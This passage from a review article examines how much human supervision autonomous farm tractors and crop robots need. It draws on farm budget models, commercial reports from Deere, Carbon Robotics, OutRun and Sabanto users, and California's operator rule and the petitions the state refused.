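At the model's hired wage of £9.75 an hour, the same supervision costs £8 a hectare at 10% and £78 at 100%. The result therefore depends a good deal on who supervises. A farmer who would otherwise be idle might reasonably value the time at less than the model does.

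### Full supervision favours large farms

In *Lessons to be learned in adoption of autonomous equipment for field crops*, Lowenberg-DeBoer, Behrendt and colleagues (2021) used the model to compare supervision shares of 10%, 50% and 100%. At 10%, the supervisor is on call. At 50%, the supervisor has to be at the field all the time but can spend half that time on other work, such as selling grain from a computer in a parked vehicle. At 100%, the supervisor only watches the robots, as some safety rules require.

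With full supervision, growing wheat on the 66 ha farm costs more with robots than with ordinary machines. The farm has one set of robots, so the supervisor works as many hours as a driver would, and the farm also pays about £23,000 for satellite guidance and control software.

With full supervision, the 500 ha farm still saves about £11 a tonne, only £2 less than with supervision for 10% of machine time. One reason is that one person in the study can watch all the robots at once, so with three sets in the field, full supervision takes a third of an hour of labour per machine hour. The larger farm can also use hired workers for some of the extra hours. At £9.75 an hour, raising labour from 10% to 33% of machine time adds about £18 a hectare, or £2 a tonne, which matches the fall in savings in the model.

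Full supervision therefore puts more pressure on farms to grow. With ordinary machines, wheat costs £37 a tonne more on the smallest farm than on the largest. Robots with a 10% supervision share narrow that gap to £22, while fully supervised robots widen it to nearly £50.

The result for large farms depends on whether one person can watch three sets of machines. If each set needed its own supervisor, the 500 ha farm would lose the benefit of sharing one across all three. The study also assumes that all the robots work in the field at the same time, which is harder to arrange when fields are small and scattered.

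Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues considered whether lighter machines might raise yields by compacting the soil less. With a 10% gain, even fully supervised robots would produce wheat for £152 a tonne on the smallest farm and £109 on the largest, but nobody had tested that gain in the field. They also considered fencing people out instead of watching for them. Deer fencing would cost about £9,000 for a four-hectare field and £136,000 for the whole 66 ha farm, more than tripling the farm's investment in growing crops with robots.

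### When to stay beside the field

The main results of the original English study held with up to 50% on-site supervision. A farmer may still benefit from supervising more than the minimum, because a robot that stops while its supervisor is elsewhere loses working time, and at sowing or harvest that time can be worth more than the supervisor's wage.

Maritan, Lowenberg-DeBoer and colleagues (2022), in *Economically optimal farmer supervision of crop robots*, used the model to estimate how much supervision farmers would choose if the law required none. They compared four scenarios, in which robots needed different amounts of human intervention, with two baselines, and looked for the points at which on-site supervision became better than remote supervision. The best amount of supervision ranged from 13% to 85% of machine field time, depending on how many interventions the job required, where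 the supervisor was and how many robots were working.

All of these shares are above the 10% in the earlier model. At the highest, 85%, a farm with one robot would save only 15% of a driver's hours. Supervising such a robot 85% of the time may be the best way to run it, but the farmer might still be better off with an ordinary tractor.

A simplified calculation shows how the three factors work together. It uses the shadow price, the amount a farm would gain from one more unit of a scarce resource. In the original model of the 284 ha farm, an extra eight-hour day of robot tractor time is worth about £624 (£78 an hour) in October, when the farm is sowing its winter crops, and £42 (£5 an hour) in November.

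Suppose a supervisor elsewhere on the farm takes ten minutes to reach a stopped robot, five minutes to fix it and ten minutes to get back. Each call takes 25 minutes of paid time, which costs £4.06 at £9.75 an hour. The robot also stands idle during the ten minutes it takes the supervisor to arrive, which costs £13 in October and 87p in November. The farm could instead pay somebody £9.75 an hour to stay at the field.

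| | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one call to a supervisor elsewhere | £17.06 | £4.93 |
| One robot: staying at the field pays if it stops more often than | Every 1 h 45 min | Every 30 min |
| Three robots: staying at the field pays if each stops more often than | Every 5 h 15 min | Every 1 h 30 min |

A robot that needed help every 13.5 minutes, as CropFollow did in maize, would justify keeping a person at the field in either month. A more reliable robot might justify it in October but not in November. If the supervisor needed 30 minutes to reach the field instead of ten, staying there in October would pay even for a single robot that stopped once every five hours.

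The thresholds will differ between farms because the shadow price depends on how scarce machine time is on each farm. A farm with a spare tractor loses little when one robot waits, so it can leave its robots alone for longer. The calculation also treats a supervisor's time at the field between calls as wasted. A supervisor who can do other work there should stay even if the robots stop less often.

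### Large machines on an Indiana farm

The English robots replace large machines with small ones. Many manufacturers instead sell autonomy for the large machines farmers already use, which saves labour but doesn't make the equipment cheaper. *The economics of US row crop production with large-scale autonomous machines* (Strine, Fiechter and Lowenberg-DeBoer, 2025) models this case for a 2,610 ha farm in Indiana growing equal areas of maize and soybeans.

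They solved the model for 72,026 scenarios. Intervention time ranged from 10% to 90% of machine hours, and efficiency from 50% to 100% of a human driver's. They also varied the hardware cost, subscription fee, wage, daily working hours, and whether the farm could hire anyone.

In the case they consider most likely in the near term, intervention takes 10% of machine time and the robots are 80% as efficient as drivers. The equipment costs $40,000 per tractor or other powered machine, and the subscription costs $7.41 per hectare for each field operation. Because the robots work 18 hours a day and the ordinary machines work 12, the robots can do about 20% more in a day despite their lower efficiency. The exception is the soybean harvest, where the model limits both to ten hours a day.

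The best case assumes full efficiency, 21 hours a day, $30,000 of equipment per machine and a fee of $2.47. The table compares each result with that of ordinary machines on a farm that can hire unlimited labour at $30 an hour.

| Machines | Can the farm hire labour? | Subscription fee? | Change in annual return per hectare | Area farmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, likely case | Yes | Yes | −$63.41 | 2,610 ha |
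| Robots, likely case | Yes | No | +$4.68 | 2,610 ha |
| Robots, best case | Yes | Yes | −$7.70 | 2,610 ha |
| Robots, best case | Yes | No | +$15.02 | 2,610 ha |
| Ordinary machines | No | No | −$1,631.20 | 1,084 ha |
| Robots, likely case | No | Yes | −$81.60 | 2,610 ha |
| Robots, best case | No | Yes | −$15.47 | 2,610 ha |

In the likely case, robots cut hired labour from 1,536 hours a year to 131. At $30 an hour this saves about $42,000, or only $16 a hectare on such a large farm, while the subscription costs $68 a hectare. For the robots to break even, the fee would have to fall from $7.41 to about 50 cents per hectare for each operation.

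Wages would have to rise a lot to have the same effect. Strine and colleagues calculate that even in the best case with the lowest fee, robots pay only if hired labour costs more than $44 an hour. The same arithmetic gives a break-even wage of nearly $150 an hour in the likely case.

In every scenario that came close to profitability, people intervened for 10% of machine time. Reducing this further would save this farm little, because the remaining 131 hours of hired labour cost only about $1.50 a hectare. A farmer negotiating with a manufacturer should therefore worry more about the fee than about whether the robot needs help for 10% or 5% of the time.

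These returns don't include a charge for the owner's work, so supervision by the owner costs nothing in the model until the owner runs out of hours. This suits farm families who live on the farm's profits instead of a wage, but it understates the cost to an owner who would rather spend the time on something else.

### When nobody is available to hire

The result is very different if the farm cannot hire anyone. An owner working alone with ordinary machines can crop only 1,084 of the 2,610 hectares, but the farm still has to pay for its machines and buildings. With robots in the likely case, the same owner can farm all the land and earn about $1,550 more per hectare than with ordinary machines.

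This is probably an upper limit on the benefit, because the model does not allow an owner with 1,500 idle hectares to rent out some of the land, bring in a contractor or sell unneeded machines. Many farms also fall between the two extremes and can find workers for most of the year but not for the harvest.

Even the robot farm earns less when it cannot hire anyone. Losing the last 131 hours of hired work reduces its return by another $18 a hectare, or about $47,000 a year. That is more than $360 for each missing hour, probably because the shortage comes at planting or harvest, when a delay costs the most. For a farmer short of workers, the amount of supervision the robots need in the busiest weeks therefore matters as well as the total over the year.

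Robots might also allow a farm to expand without buying more machines. With hired labour available, the Indiana machines could work 3,262 ha with drivers and, in the likely case, 3,528 ha as robots. The larger robot farm earned about $107,000 a year more than the conventional one, but about $85,000 less when Strine and colleagues assumed that heavier use would make the machines lose value faster. In the best case, robots could work 4,699 ha and earned more than the conventional farm with or without the faster loss of value.

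### A slow robot that takes more of the farmer's time

A low supervision share can still mean a lot of work if the robot is slow. Maritan, Spykman and colleagues (2025), in *An economic, environmental, and social analysis of autonomous mechanical weeding*, modelled a FarmDroid FD20, a solar-powered robot that sows and weeds sugar beet, on a 36.9 ha farm in Bavaria. They counted supervision, interventions and moving the robot between fields as skilled work for the farming family.

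The table gives the family's and hired weeders' time in working days per hectare of sugar beet.

| Farm | Family's time without robot | Family's time with robot | Hired weeding without robot | Hired weeding with robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.45–0.47 | 2.22–2.46 | None | None |
| Organic | 0.79–0.84 | 3.26–3.63 | 18 | 2.7 |

On the conventional farm, the robot makes eight slow weeding passes, while ordinary spraying takes two fast ones. The family works about five times as long on the beet, and the farm's average annual return falls from a profit of €8,663 to a loss of €2,750. On the organic farm, the robot replaces most of the hand weeding, and the return rises from €7,577 to €10,373. The family also works more there, but it needs far fewer seasonal workers.

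The robot's original safety certificate limited it to 0.3 metres a second. At that speed, a machine three metres wide would need about three hours per hectare for each pass, or 25 hours for eight passes. Supervising 10% of that time would take 2.5 hours, and supervising 50% would take 12.5 hours. At the study's family labour rate of €21 an hour, this would cost about €52 or €260 a hectare.

*Plant Protection Robots in Vegetable Farming* reports that a Swiss prototype for hoeing and spot-spraying cut pesticide use by 75% over a season of salad crops but needed more labour per hectare than conventional equipment. *Optimal use of agricultural robot in arable crop rotation*, which models a robot working alongside a tractor on a 200 ha Dutch farm, found that remote supervision time was an important factor in how much the farm should use the robot. Higher labour and fuel prices made the robot more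 useful.

### Testing the 10% figure

The English, Indiana and Bavarian models are all based on the same linear programme, and James Lowenberg-DeBoer co-wrote every study that uses them. So although 10% appears in several papers, they are not independent evidence that a farmer can achieve it.

The Hands Free Hectare was also too small to establish the figure. At the model's eight machine hours per hectare, two crops on one hectare would take about 16 hours of field work. If a robot needed help once an hour for six minutes on average, with the timing and length varying at random, the supervision share measured over 16 hours could easily be anything from 3% to 17%. In addition, the people supervising the machines were the engineers who had built them, and the field was flat and rectangular.

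Under the same assumptions, about 200 hours of machine work would be enough to measure the share to within a fifth of its value. At eight hours per hectare, that is one season on 25 ha. The trial would need several farms, because a long trial on one farm cannot show how much the share depends on field shape, weather or the farmer.

Each farm would need to record when the robot was working, when it stopped, and when somebody began and finished dealing with it. The human time should include travel, dismissing alerts, checking the quality of the work and moving the robot to the next field. If the record left out travel, a remote supervisor who travelled for 20 minutes to make a five-minute repair would be recorded as working for five minutes instead of 25. The farms should also record how long the robots waited for help and how many robots one person looked after, since both affect whether on-site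 supervision pays.

The work supervisors can do between calls is the hardest thing to measure. The 50% case assumes a person at the edge of the field can use half the time productively, and the 10% case assumes an on-call farmer can use 90% of it. A single six-minute call leaves most of an hour free, but six separate one-minute alerts may make it impossible to repair a machine or hold a meeting. A diary of the other work supervisors finish, kept alongside the robot's log, would show how much of the saved time a farm can use.

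## Reports from commercial machines on working farms

Farmers can now buy driverless tractors, which cover far more ground in a season than most research robots do in a trial. Records from these tractors could show whether it is realistic for supervision to take 10% of machine time. So far, however, companies, dealers and farmers have mainly reported acres covered and hours run. Few have reported the number of stops, and none has reported how long people spent dealing with them.

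The machines are still rare. Deere expected to ship just over ten driverless tractors in autumn 2022 (Vision Systems Design, *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor*, 2022). In November 2025 its technology chief, Jahmy Hindman, said the number of farms using its driverless tillage system "would round up to 100" (Reichenberger, *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress*, 2025). Sabanto, an Iowa company that sells conversion kits for smaller tractors, says it has 200 to 300 in use.

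The products differ most in who has to respond when the tractor stops.

| Machine | Who responds first | What that person can do remotely |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon AutoTractor | An operator in the company's control centre | Take control of the tractor |
| Deere tillage tractor | Reviewers at a Deere subsidiary, then the farmer | Send the tractor around an obstacle |
| Sabanto planting tractor | The farmer, by phone or tablet | Fix the problem, let planting continue, or send the tractor to a meeting point |
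| OutRun tillage tractor | The farmer, by phone | Override the stop |
| OutRun grain cart | The driver of a combine in the same field | Direct the cart from a tablet |

### A control centre run by the manufacturer

Carbon Robotics, which also makes laser weeders, launched the AutoTractor in spring 2025. It is a kit of cameras, radar, a safety bumper and a control box that fits certain John Deere tractors. According to GeekWire, trained operators at the company's control centre in Richland, Washington, monitor the tractors and can take over. The company told Via Satellite that each kit comes with its own Starlink satellite connection, even if the tractor already has one.

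Vision Systems Design's *Carbon Robotics Launches Autonomous Tractor Kit* gives two examples of obstacles an AutoTractor might encounter, an irrigation pipe and a coyote. The tractor stops, and an operator looks at the scene through its cameras. The operator can wait for the coyote to leave or steer around the pipe while the farmer carries on with other work. If the pipe has to be moved, someone on the farm has to do it.

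Chief executive Paul Mikesell told GeekWire that farmers find it unacceptable to repeatedly return after eight hours and find that a tractor stopped after 45 minutes. Each such stop leaves about 90% of the planned work undone, even if a person could have fixed the problem in seconds.

Carbon Robotics' claims about reliability have little independent support. *Carbon Robotics introduces the new Carbon AutoTractor autonomy kit* (Oitzman, 2025) quotes Brandon Munn, a farm manager at Columbia Basin Onion, as saying that driverless operation let the farm work more hours and made night shifts safer. He gave no figures. The launch reports also omit how often operators take over and how many tractors each operator watches.

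A remote operator could supervise quite a large number of tractors, because they do not have to walk to them. Suppose each tractor runs for 54 minutes between stops, as in the earlier queue example, but the operator can clear a stop in one minute. One operator could then supervise 20 tractors and be busy 36% of the time, with about 19.5 tractors working on average. Tractors on different farms are also less likely to stop at the same time than ten robots in the same rain shower.

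But a remote operator knows less about the farm and may have to ask the farmer whether a pipe is safe to drive over. The farmer also still pays for the supervision, because Carbon Robotics charges by the hour.

### Deere's image reviewers

Deere presents its system as run by farmers from a phone, but people working for the company also review pictures of obstacles. In 2022 a Deere engineering director told Vision Systems Design that several people independently checked the images whenever a tractor stopped for an unknown object. If they all agreed it was a false alarm, they restarted the tractor, and the whole process took about 23 seconds. If the object was real, the farmer could come and move it or send the tractor around it, leaving a small area untilled.

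Deere later bought SparkAI, a company that did this kind of reviewing. Miller (2023), in *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech*, reports that its staff could clear a false alarm without telling the farmer, who received a report of the stops when the job was finished. Deere also reduced some false alarms through software. Its tractors had been stopping for birds, so engineers added an image category called "floaters" and programmed the tractors to keep going.

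The most detailed recent account comes from a dealer. Kramer (2026), in *What We’ve Learned After Two Years of John Deere Autonomous Tillage*, interviewed Tyler Zima, who manages driverless tillage at RDO Equipment, where Kramer also works. Zima described three responses to a stop:

- **Dust:** The tractor waits until the air clears and then restarts by itself.
- **An obstacle it cannot drive over:** The tractor sends five pictures to Blue River, a Deere subsidiary, where staff decide whether it can go around or needs the farmer.
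- **A person or vehicle:** The tractor stops, and somebody has to come to the field to restart it.

Kramer described the second case slightly differently, saying that the farmer uses a phone to choose what the tractor does. In AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025), a Deere manager also said farmers could tell the tractor to go around an obstacle. Both accounts may be right if the reviewers handle the clear cases and refer the others to the farmer.

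Quick reviews greatly reduce the time a tractor loses to false alarms. At 23 seconds per review, ten false alarms an hour would stop the tractor for less than four minutes. If a busy farmer took five minutes to answer each one, the tractor would be idle for most of the hour.

A farmer's own count of stops is also an unreliable measure of how often the machine needs human help, because Blue River's reviewers clear some stops themselves. If they cleared nine out of ten, the farmer would handle only the remaining tenth. This saves the farm labor, but the manufacturer has taken over part of the supervision, and the budget models would have to include its cost in the subscription fee.

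### How long the tractors ran

Seven RDO customers were using Deere's system in autumn 2025, and the dealer's driverless tractors covered 13,000 acres (about 5,300 ha) that year. Zima recalled that in 2024 the machines worked little of the time and stopped for many things he thought they should have ignored. He said they had improved greatly by autumn 2025 but did not give the number of stops in either year.

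He reported that the tractors were in the field on roughly 70 days that autumn. On almost half of those days they ran for at least five hours, not necessarily without a break. They ran for more than 12 hours on only a few days. It isn't clear whether these hours are for each tractor or for all seven together.

On either reading, the tractors worked far fewer hours than in the budget models. Strine and colleagues assumed 18 hours a day in their likely case, and the English model used 22. If farms get only five or six hours from a driverless tractor on many days, they will not gain the extra daily capacity calculated in those models.

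Farmers probably chose some of the short days. Kramer mentioned retired farmers and teachers who drive a tractor from nine to five, after which it can continue alone into the evening. One customer left his tractor running for three or four hours while he went to his daughter's volleyball game. These uses may be valuable, but they add a few hours to a driver's day and do not replace the driver.

Wind and dust cause some of the other lost hours. Zima said the tractor stops when dust covers about 70% of the cameras' view, and that a tailwind can make it repeatedly stop and restart. Hindman told Reichenberger that experienced users now redraw their field boundaries and guidance lines so the tractor works at a better angle to the wind. RDO also removed awkward shapes from its field maps. Farmers are making their fields more structured, as engineers do with factories, because the robot cannot yet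 handle the fields as they are.

Deere initially charged about $4 an acre, according to Zima, and for 2026 it switched to a fee that covers unlimited acres. The old price, about $9.90 a hectare, is higher than the $7.41 per operation in Strine and colleagues' likely case. Even at $7.41, robots were unprofitable in that case for a farm that could hire workers.

### OutRun in tillage

OutRun is a conversion kit from PTx Trimble, part of the machinery maker AGCO. According to PTx Trimble's sponsored article *What Autonomy Could Mean to Your Farm*, the farmer calibrates the system, drives around the field's boundary and marks obstacles such as trees and waterways. If the tractor later senses an object in its path, it stops and sends an alert, and the farmer can check the live video and override the stop. The article does not mention company staff reviewing the images first.

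The best figures on stops come from Kyle Ledford, an Illinois farmer, in AgWeb's *Solving the Labor Gap*. His family used OutRun to pull a chisel plough over 1,200 acres (486 ha) in autumn 2025. The tractor stopped three or four times because it got too close to a preset boundary. Each time, somebody had to drive to the field and reboot the system, which works out to one trip for every 300 to 400 acres.

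If the tractor ploughed about ten acres an hour, it went 30 to 40 hours between these trips. That is well beyond the eight hours of Level 3 on Chowdhary and colleagues' scale of autonomy. But the article describes this as the only technical problem, so the count probably leaves out obstacle alerts that the family answered by phone, as well as refuelling and routine checks. Tillage is also easy for a robot because there is no crop to run over and no narrow corridor to follow.

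Ledford and his father hauled and spread fertiliser while the autonomous tractor worked. Ledford was still reluctant to use it where it might run into a wet spot. A camera may show wet soil only as a slightly darker patch, and a bogged-down tractor needs another machine to pull it out. The system saved the family a driver in good conditions, but Ledford still had to judge when to use it.

In Precision Farming Dealer's *Farmers Gain Trust in Autonomy with PTx OutRun Retrofit Kit*, dealer Bill Lehmkuhl reported a few early glitches with OutRun but nothing major. Dealers see more machines than any one farmer does, but they also have an interest in selling them.

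Garvey (2026), in *OutRun tillage automation system released*, says the tillage version went on general sale in 2026 for implements up to about 55 feet wide, the limit of its cameras' view. In September 2025 he had reported a price of $50,000 to $60,000 for the hardware and $15,000 a year for the service. Because the service fee is fixed, the cost per hectare depends heavily on use. If the Ledfords paid that fee and used the kit only for those 1,200 acres, the service would cost $31 a hectare. The kit would have to cover about 5,000 acres a year to bring this down to the $7.41 in the Indiana model.

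### Planting 2,000 acres in Kentucky

Quint Pottinger grows maize, soybeans and small grains near New Haven, Kentucky. He sold two 40-foot planters and two large tractors, and fitted a Sabanto kit to a 135-horsepower tractor that pulls a 20-foot planter. He says he paid full price and received no help from a company or research project. In autumn 2025 the tractor sowed 500 acres of winter grain, and in spring 2026 he set out to plant about 2,000 acres of maize and soybeans.

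Pottinger described his plan to Miller (2026) in *Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm*. Whichever worker came from that direction in the morning would fill the planter with seed and refuel the tractor. Pottinger would check the machine at noon, another worker would check it at the end of the day, and Pottinger would check it remotely at about 11 p.m. If the planter was going to run out of seed overnight, he would send the tractor to wait at the seed trailer.

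When the tractor or planter raises an alert, Pottinger sees it on a tablet. He can correct the problem remotely, let planting continue if it is minor, or send the tractor to a set place for inspection. As with OutRun, the published descriptions don't mention vendor staff who clear alerts before they reach the farmer.

The accounts of his spring differ on how much the tractor worked.

| Account | Hours a day | Area planted |
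|---|---|---|
| Miller, before planting | 16 on average (planned) | 7 acres an hour (planned) |
| AgWeb's *Kentucky Farmer Saves Thousands of Dollars Letting a Robot Run the Planter*, during planting | 12 | About 10 acres an hour |
| Precision Farming Dealer's *Innovative Farmer Plants Entire Crop Autonomously*, after planting | Up to 20 | About 100 acres a day |
| Morgan (2026), in *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously*, at harvest | About 18 | Not given |

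The hourly rate of ten acres is too high. A 20-foot planter moving at 3.5 mph, the speed given in the same account, covers at most 8.5 acres an hour even if it never turns or stops. The daily figure of 100 acres is more plausible, and planting that much would take at least 12 hours at that speed.

If the tractor was out from 6 a.m. until midnight, it spent up to six hours of an average day turning, refilling, changing fields and waiting for help. It would be useful to know how those hours were divided, because waiting is the part that better supervision could reduce. None of the four accounts gives the number of alerts, stops or rescues.

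A 10% supervision share of a 16-hour day is 96 minutes, or 24 minutes for each of the four planned checks. That seems enough for a quick look from home but tight for a visit that includes travelling, refuelling and filling the planter. It also leaves no time for unexpected stops.

Pottinger told Precision Farming Dealer that at first he felt he had to check the planter every five minutes, but that he checked less often as he came to trust its text alerts. If each check took 30 seconds, checking that often would have used 10% of his time and repeatedly interrupted his other work. Sabanto recommends a check every four hours, combined with a refill or maintenance.

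He could check the planter's work on his tablet, where a Precision Planting monitor showed sensor readings of seed depth, spacing and contact with the soil. At 3.5 mph the planter had trouble reaching the right depth, so he slowed it to 2.8 mph. Planting the field took an hour and a half longer, but no driver had to stay up for it. Without the sensors, he might not have noticed the shallow planting until the maize came up unevenly.

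The tractor also could not reverse, so Pottinger and his workers had to plant the corners themselves. Anyone who took over manually had to return the tractor to exactly where it had stopped before it could resume. It could not legally drive itself on public roads, so Pottinger gave up some fields and kept others that let it cross between neighbouring land. He expected to need the roads only three or four times.

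Pottinger says the driverless tractor freed two people to help with the harvest in the autumn, one who would have driven it and one who would have brought seed. He had already found that stopping whenever something ran out was inefficient, and had begun to set an acreage limit so that fuel, seed and maintenance were all needed at the same time. This planning probably saved more human time than any change to the robot's software, since four trips to a field require about four times as much travel as one.

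The Kentucky Department of Agriculture estimates that fewer than 50 US farms plant this way, according to Precision Farming Dealer. Pottinger's results therefore come from an early and enthusiastic user. High Plains Journal's *Sabanto Expands Autonomous Planting Capabilities* (2026) reports that Sabanto added planting support for the monitor he uses in November 2026. This may make the arrangement easier for other farms to copy.

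### A grain cart directed from the combine

OutRun also has a version in which the supervisor works in the same field. A combine harvester fills its grain tank within minutes, so a tractor normally pulls a cart alongside to let the combine unload without stopping. With OutRun, the combine driver uses a tablet to call the driverless tractor and cart, then sends them to unload at a truck, according to Farm Contractor & Large Scale Farmer.

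The tractor scans its surroundings with laser, radar, thermal and ordinary cameras. When it detects something, it slows down. If the object does not move away, the tractor stops and, if necessary, alerts the combine driver, according to PTx Trimble's *OutRun Harvest Autonomous Technology*. The driver can often see what is wrong from across the field, and is close enough to walk over.

This arrangement makes a long, unnoticed stop unlikely because the combine soon fills up and cannot continue without the cart, whereas a tillage tractor can stand idle all night without affecting anyone else's work. But every trip to the cart also stops the harvest, and a combine driver cannot carry the load instead, as a strawberry picker can when a tray robot breaks down.

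Farm Contractor & Large Scale Farmer adds that PTx Trimble sees the greatest benefit where a driverless tractor tills directly behind the combine and the combine driver answers its alerts while continuing to harvest. One person would then be in charge of three machines while driving one of them. In the Manitoba experiments, people took longer to respond to a warning when they were also playing a computer game, and harvesting is more demanding than that. PTx Trimble has not published response times or stop counts that would show how well drivers manage.

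No manufacturer discussed here gives a tested number of machines per person. John Deere's *Getting Started with Autonomous Tillage* comes closest, which suggests that one person could manage several driverless machines but gives no number.

### The jobs that remain

All of these systems need a map, which somebody has to make by driving the boundary of every field with a positioning receiver. Zima explained that satellite images are not accurate enough to keep a tractor clear of fence posts. RDO first mapped fields as exactly as it could, then found that simpler shapes worked better. As a rule of thumb, it leaves out any strip narrower than about four passes of the implement, and a person has to till those strips.

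Before each job, someone also sets the depth and angle of the tool. With Deere's system, the operator sets up the turns from the cab, chooses a starting point, then gets out and walks about 150 feet away. The operator can then start the tractor from a phone, and the tractor sounds its horn and flashes its lights before it moves. The farmer can adjust the tool and the speed remotely afterwards.

Moving between fields can take more time than dealing with stops. A person still has to drive Deere's tractor from one field to the next, and Zima doubts that driverless operation makes sense unless the farmer can leave the machine for at least two hours. If it takes 15 minutes to bring the tractor to a field and start it, and another 15 to come back and collect it, a person spends half an hour on each field even if the machine never stops. That equals 25% of the machine's working time in a field with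 two hours of work and 5% in a field with ten.

Large fields therefore reduce the supervision share even if the robot doesn't improve, so Hindman expects the technology to suit North America before western Europe. Even there, the technology company Hexagon expects farmers to drive a tractor to the field and then switch it to driverless operation, according to an industry report covered in FarmingUK's *Driverless tractors promise farm savings but hurdles remain, report finds* (2026). Hexagon also warns that poor mobile coverage could limit machines that need a constant connection.

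People also have to clear blocked implements and replace broken parts, work that the companies' descriptions hardly mention. Deere's app can report a mechanical fault, and its cameras let the farmer look at the tool, but someone still has to go to the machine to remove a stone wedged between two tines.

### What an operator does in a self-steering tractor

The most useful independent evidence about these jobs comes from a study of a tractor that still had a driver. For *Remote Observation of Field Work on the Farm* (2021), Ju, Mandel and colleagues watched a worker cultivate maize and beets on a New York State farm that grows crops on more than 3,000 acres. The tractor steered itself by satellite but did not turn itself at the end of the row. Behind it, a Robocrop cultivator used cameras to stay lined up between the plants.

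The researchers installed three cameras, which showed the driver, the view ahead and the cultivator behind. They watched live from elsewhere, followed the tractor on a map, and typed questions that a computer voice read out in the cab. They recorded ten sessions in 2019.

The driver monitored the machines constantly and kept making small corrections. Early in the season he had to make sure the cultivator lined up with the small plants. He also had to learn where the satellite signal was weak and the tractor might lose its position. Later the cultivator's cameras could detect the plants more easily, and he knew where he could trust the system, so he had time to relax or look at his phone.

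In one session the driver said "ROCK" and put his hand on the cultivator's controls. The researchers saw no rock, only a patch of uncultivated ground. He explained that another driver had usually lifted the tool over such a patch because of a rock. He preferred to assume the rock was still there because repairs and lost time were so expensive.

The researchers saw the patch clearly but did not know what it meant, which Endsley would call perception without comprehension. A remote operator who had never worked on that farm would probably not have known either, and the cultivator could not lift itself over rocks. A driverless version would need the rocks on its map, so somebody would first have to ask the drivers where the rocks are.

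The study covers one driver, one tractor and one unusually wet season, which is too little to estimate an intervention rate. The researchers also missed some of the most relevant events. The cultivator broke a tine soon after one session ended, and other workers had to come and repair it. The researchers never managed to watch night work, when the driver said it was harder to see whether the machines were working properly. He also had the least time for the researchers when the farm was under the most pressure.

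Records of stops from commercial tractors could fill some of these gaps. Deere told Miller in 2023 that it collected image data whenever one of its tractors stopped, and its farmers received a report of stops after each job. The company could therefore publish how often its machines stop, why, and how many stops its reviewers clear. Farms would still have to supply the time that farmers spend travelling, refilling and checking.

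## Accident data, hazard analysis and supervision rules

Almost nobody has counted the injuries caused by driverless tractors, and records of stops would show only how often the tractors need help. Governments have therefore had to decide how closely people must supervise the machines without knowing how dangerous they are. California still requires an operator at the controls whenever workers are nearby, while rules elsewhere allow supervision from beside the field or remotely on a screen.

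### Why nobody knows the accident rate

In 2025 an advisory committee set up by California's Standards Board, which writes the workplace safety rules that Cal/OSHA enforces, looked for data on injuries involving autonomous tractors in California and abroad. It found almost none. According to Agri-Pulse, this is largely because accident reporting systems do not distinguish these tractors from ordinary ones. For example, a report that a tractor ran over a worker may not show whether anyone was driving.

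The lack of known injuries is weak evidence that the machines are safe, because so few of them are in use. If a fleet runs for H hours without an accident, its true accident rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ H per hour. Suppose ordinary tractors seriously injure a bystander once in a million hours. Driverless tractors would have to run for three million hours without such an injury to show that they are no worse. If 100 farms each ran one for 500 hours a year, that would take 60 years.

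Close calls are more common than serious injuries, so researchers can learn from them sooner. If there were 300 close calls for every serious injury, the same 100 farms would record about 15 a year. That would be enough to show within a few seasons which situations the sensors handle badly. However, nobody knows the real ratio, and it may differ between driverless and ordinary tractors.

John Shutske, a farm safety researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the committee that hours of operation are only a start. He also wanted to know what the machine encountered in those hours, how its safety functions performed, and whether the conditions resembled real farm work. A tractor that runs for 1,000 hours in an empty field has never had to detect a worker. Shutske suggested pooling anonymous records by task and type of sensor so that, for example, all tractors tilling with laser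 scanners would contribute to one data set.

The committee asked for data that were nationally recognised, peer-reviewed or validated by a third party (Cal/OSHA Standards Board, 2025). A manufacturer's own log would therefore need an outside check, which seems reasonable because companies have reported their machines' stops selectively.

### The operator rule

California's rule, section 3441(b), dates from 1977, according to Rice Farming. It was meant to prevent rollovers and stop workers from jumping off moving machines. *Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2019) gives the full text. Any self-propelled farm machine moving under its own power must have an operator stationed at the controls. The operator may ride somewhere other than the driver's seat if the controls for starting, accelerating, slowing and stopping are within convenient reach. That position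 must also have steering controls if the machine travels faster than 2 mph or needs steering beyond what the ground or a furrow provides.

The operator may leave the machine only if it is guided by a furrow and goes no faster than 2 mph. The operator must also have a good view of its path and of any workers nearby, stay within 10 feet of the controls, and be able to reach them without climbing, so the exception does not allow the machine to work unattended. An operator 10 feet (3 m) away can walk to the controls in about two seconds, during which the machine moves less than 2 m.

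Under this rule, a driverless tractor saves no labour. Federal workplace rules have no equivalent. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau, which represents growers, points out that the restriction covers only farms, so similar machines can work without a rider in California's parks and along its roadsides.

### Two petitions the Board refused

In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) asked the Board to allow driverless machines when used according to the manufacturer's instructions. Cal/OSHA asked AEM for those instructions, the crops and jobs it had in mind, the places where the machines were in use, and any injury data. AEM supplied none of this. It said that the data did not exist and that no machine complied with ISO 18497, the international safety standard for automated farm machines.

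Cal/OSHA's staff also visited Stavros Vougioukas, an engineer at the University of California, Davis, who showed them two self-driving prototypes. He told them the sensors might fail to prevent an injury if a worker fainted or stepped out from behind a tree. He thought farming in general still needed a human driver on board who could intervene, and said that avoiding people on foot was "not a solved problem".

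Staff at a mushroom farm where a large vehicle had killed a worker in 2018 saw a different way to detect people. A generator on the vehicle creates a magnetic field, and anyone on foot wears a receiver that sounds an alarm when the vehicle comes too close. Unlike a camera, the system does not need a clear view of the person, which would help where leaves block the view. But it protects only people wearing a receiver, and a child or visitor probably would not have one.

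Berg recommended refusing the petition until manufacturers had performance data that "conclusively demonstrates" safety. Judging by the 60-year calculation, that standard is almost impossible to meet for a rare kind of accident. A better objection to AEM's proposal was that it would have let each manufacturer write its own safety rules. The Cal/OSHA Standards Board refused the petition in May 2019 (*Petition File No. 571 Decision*, 2019).

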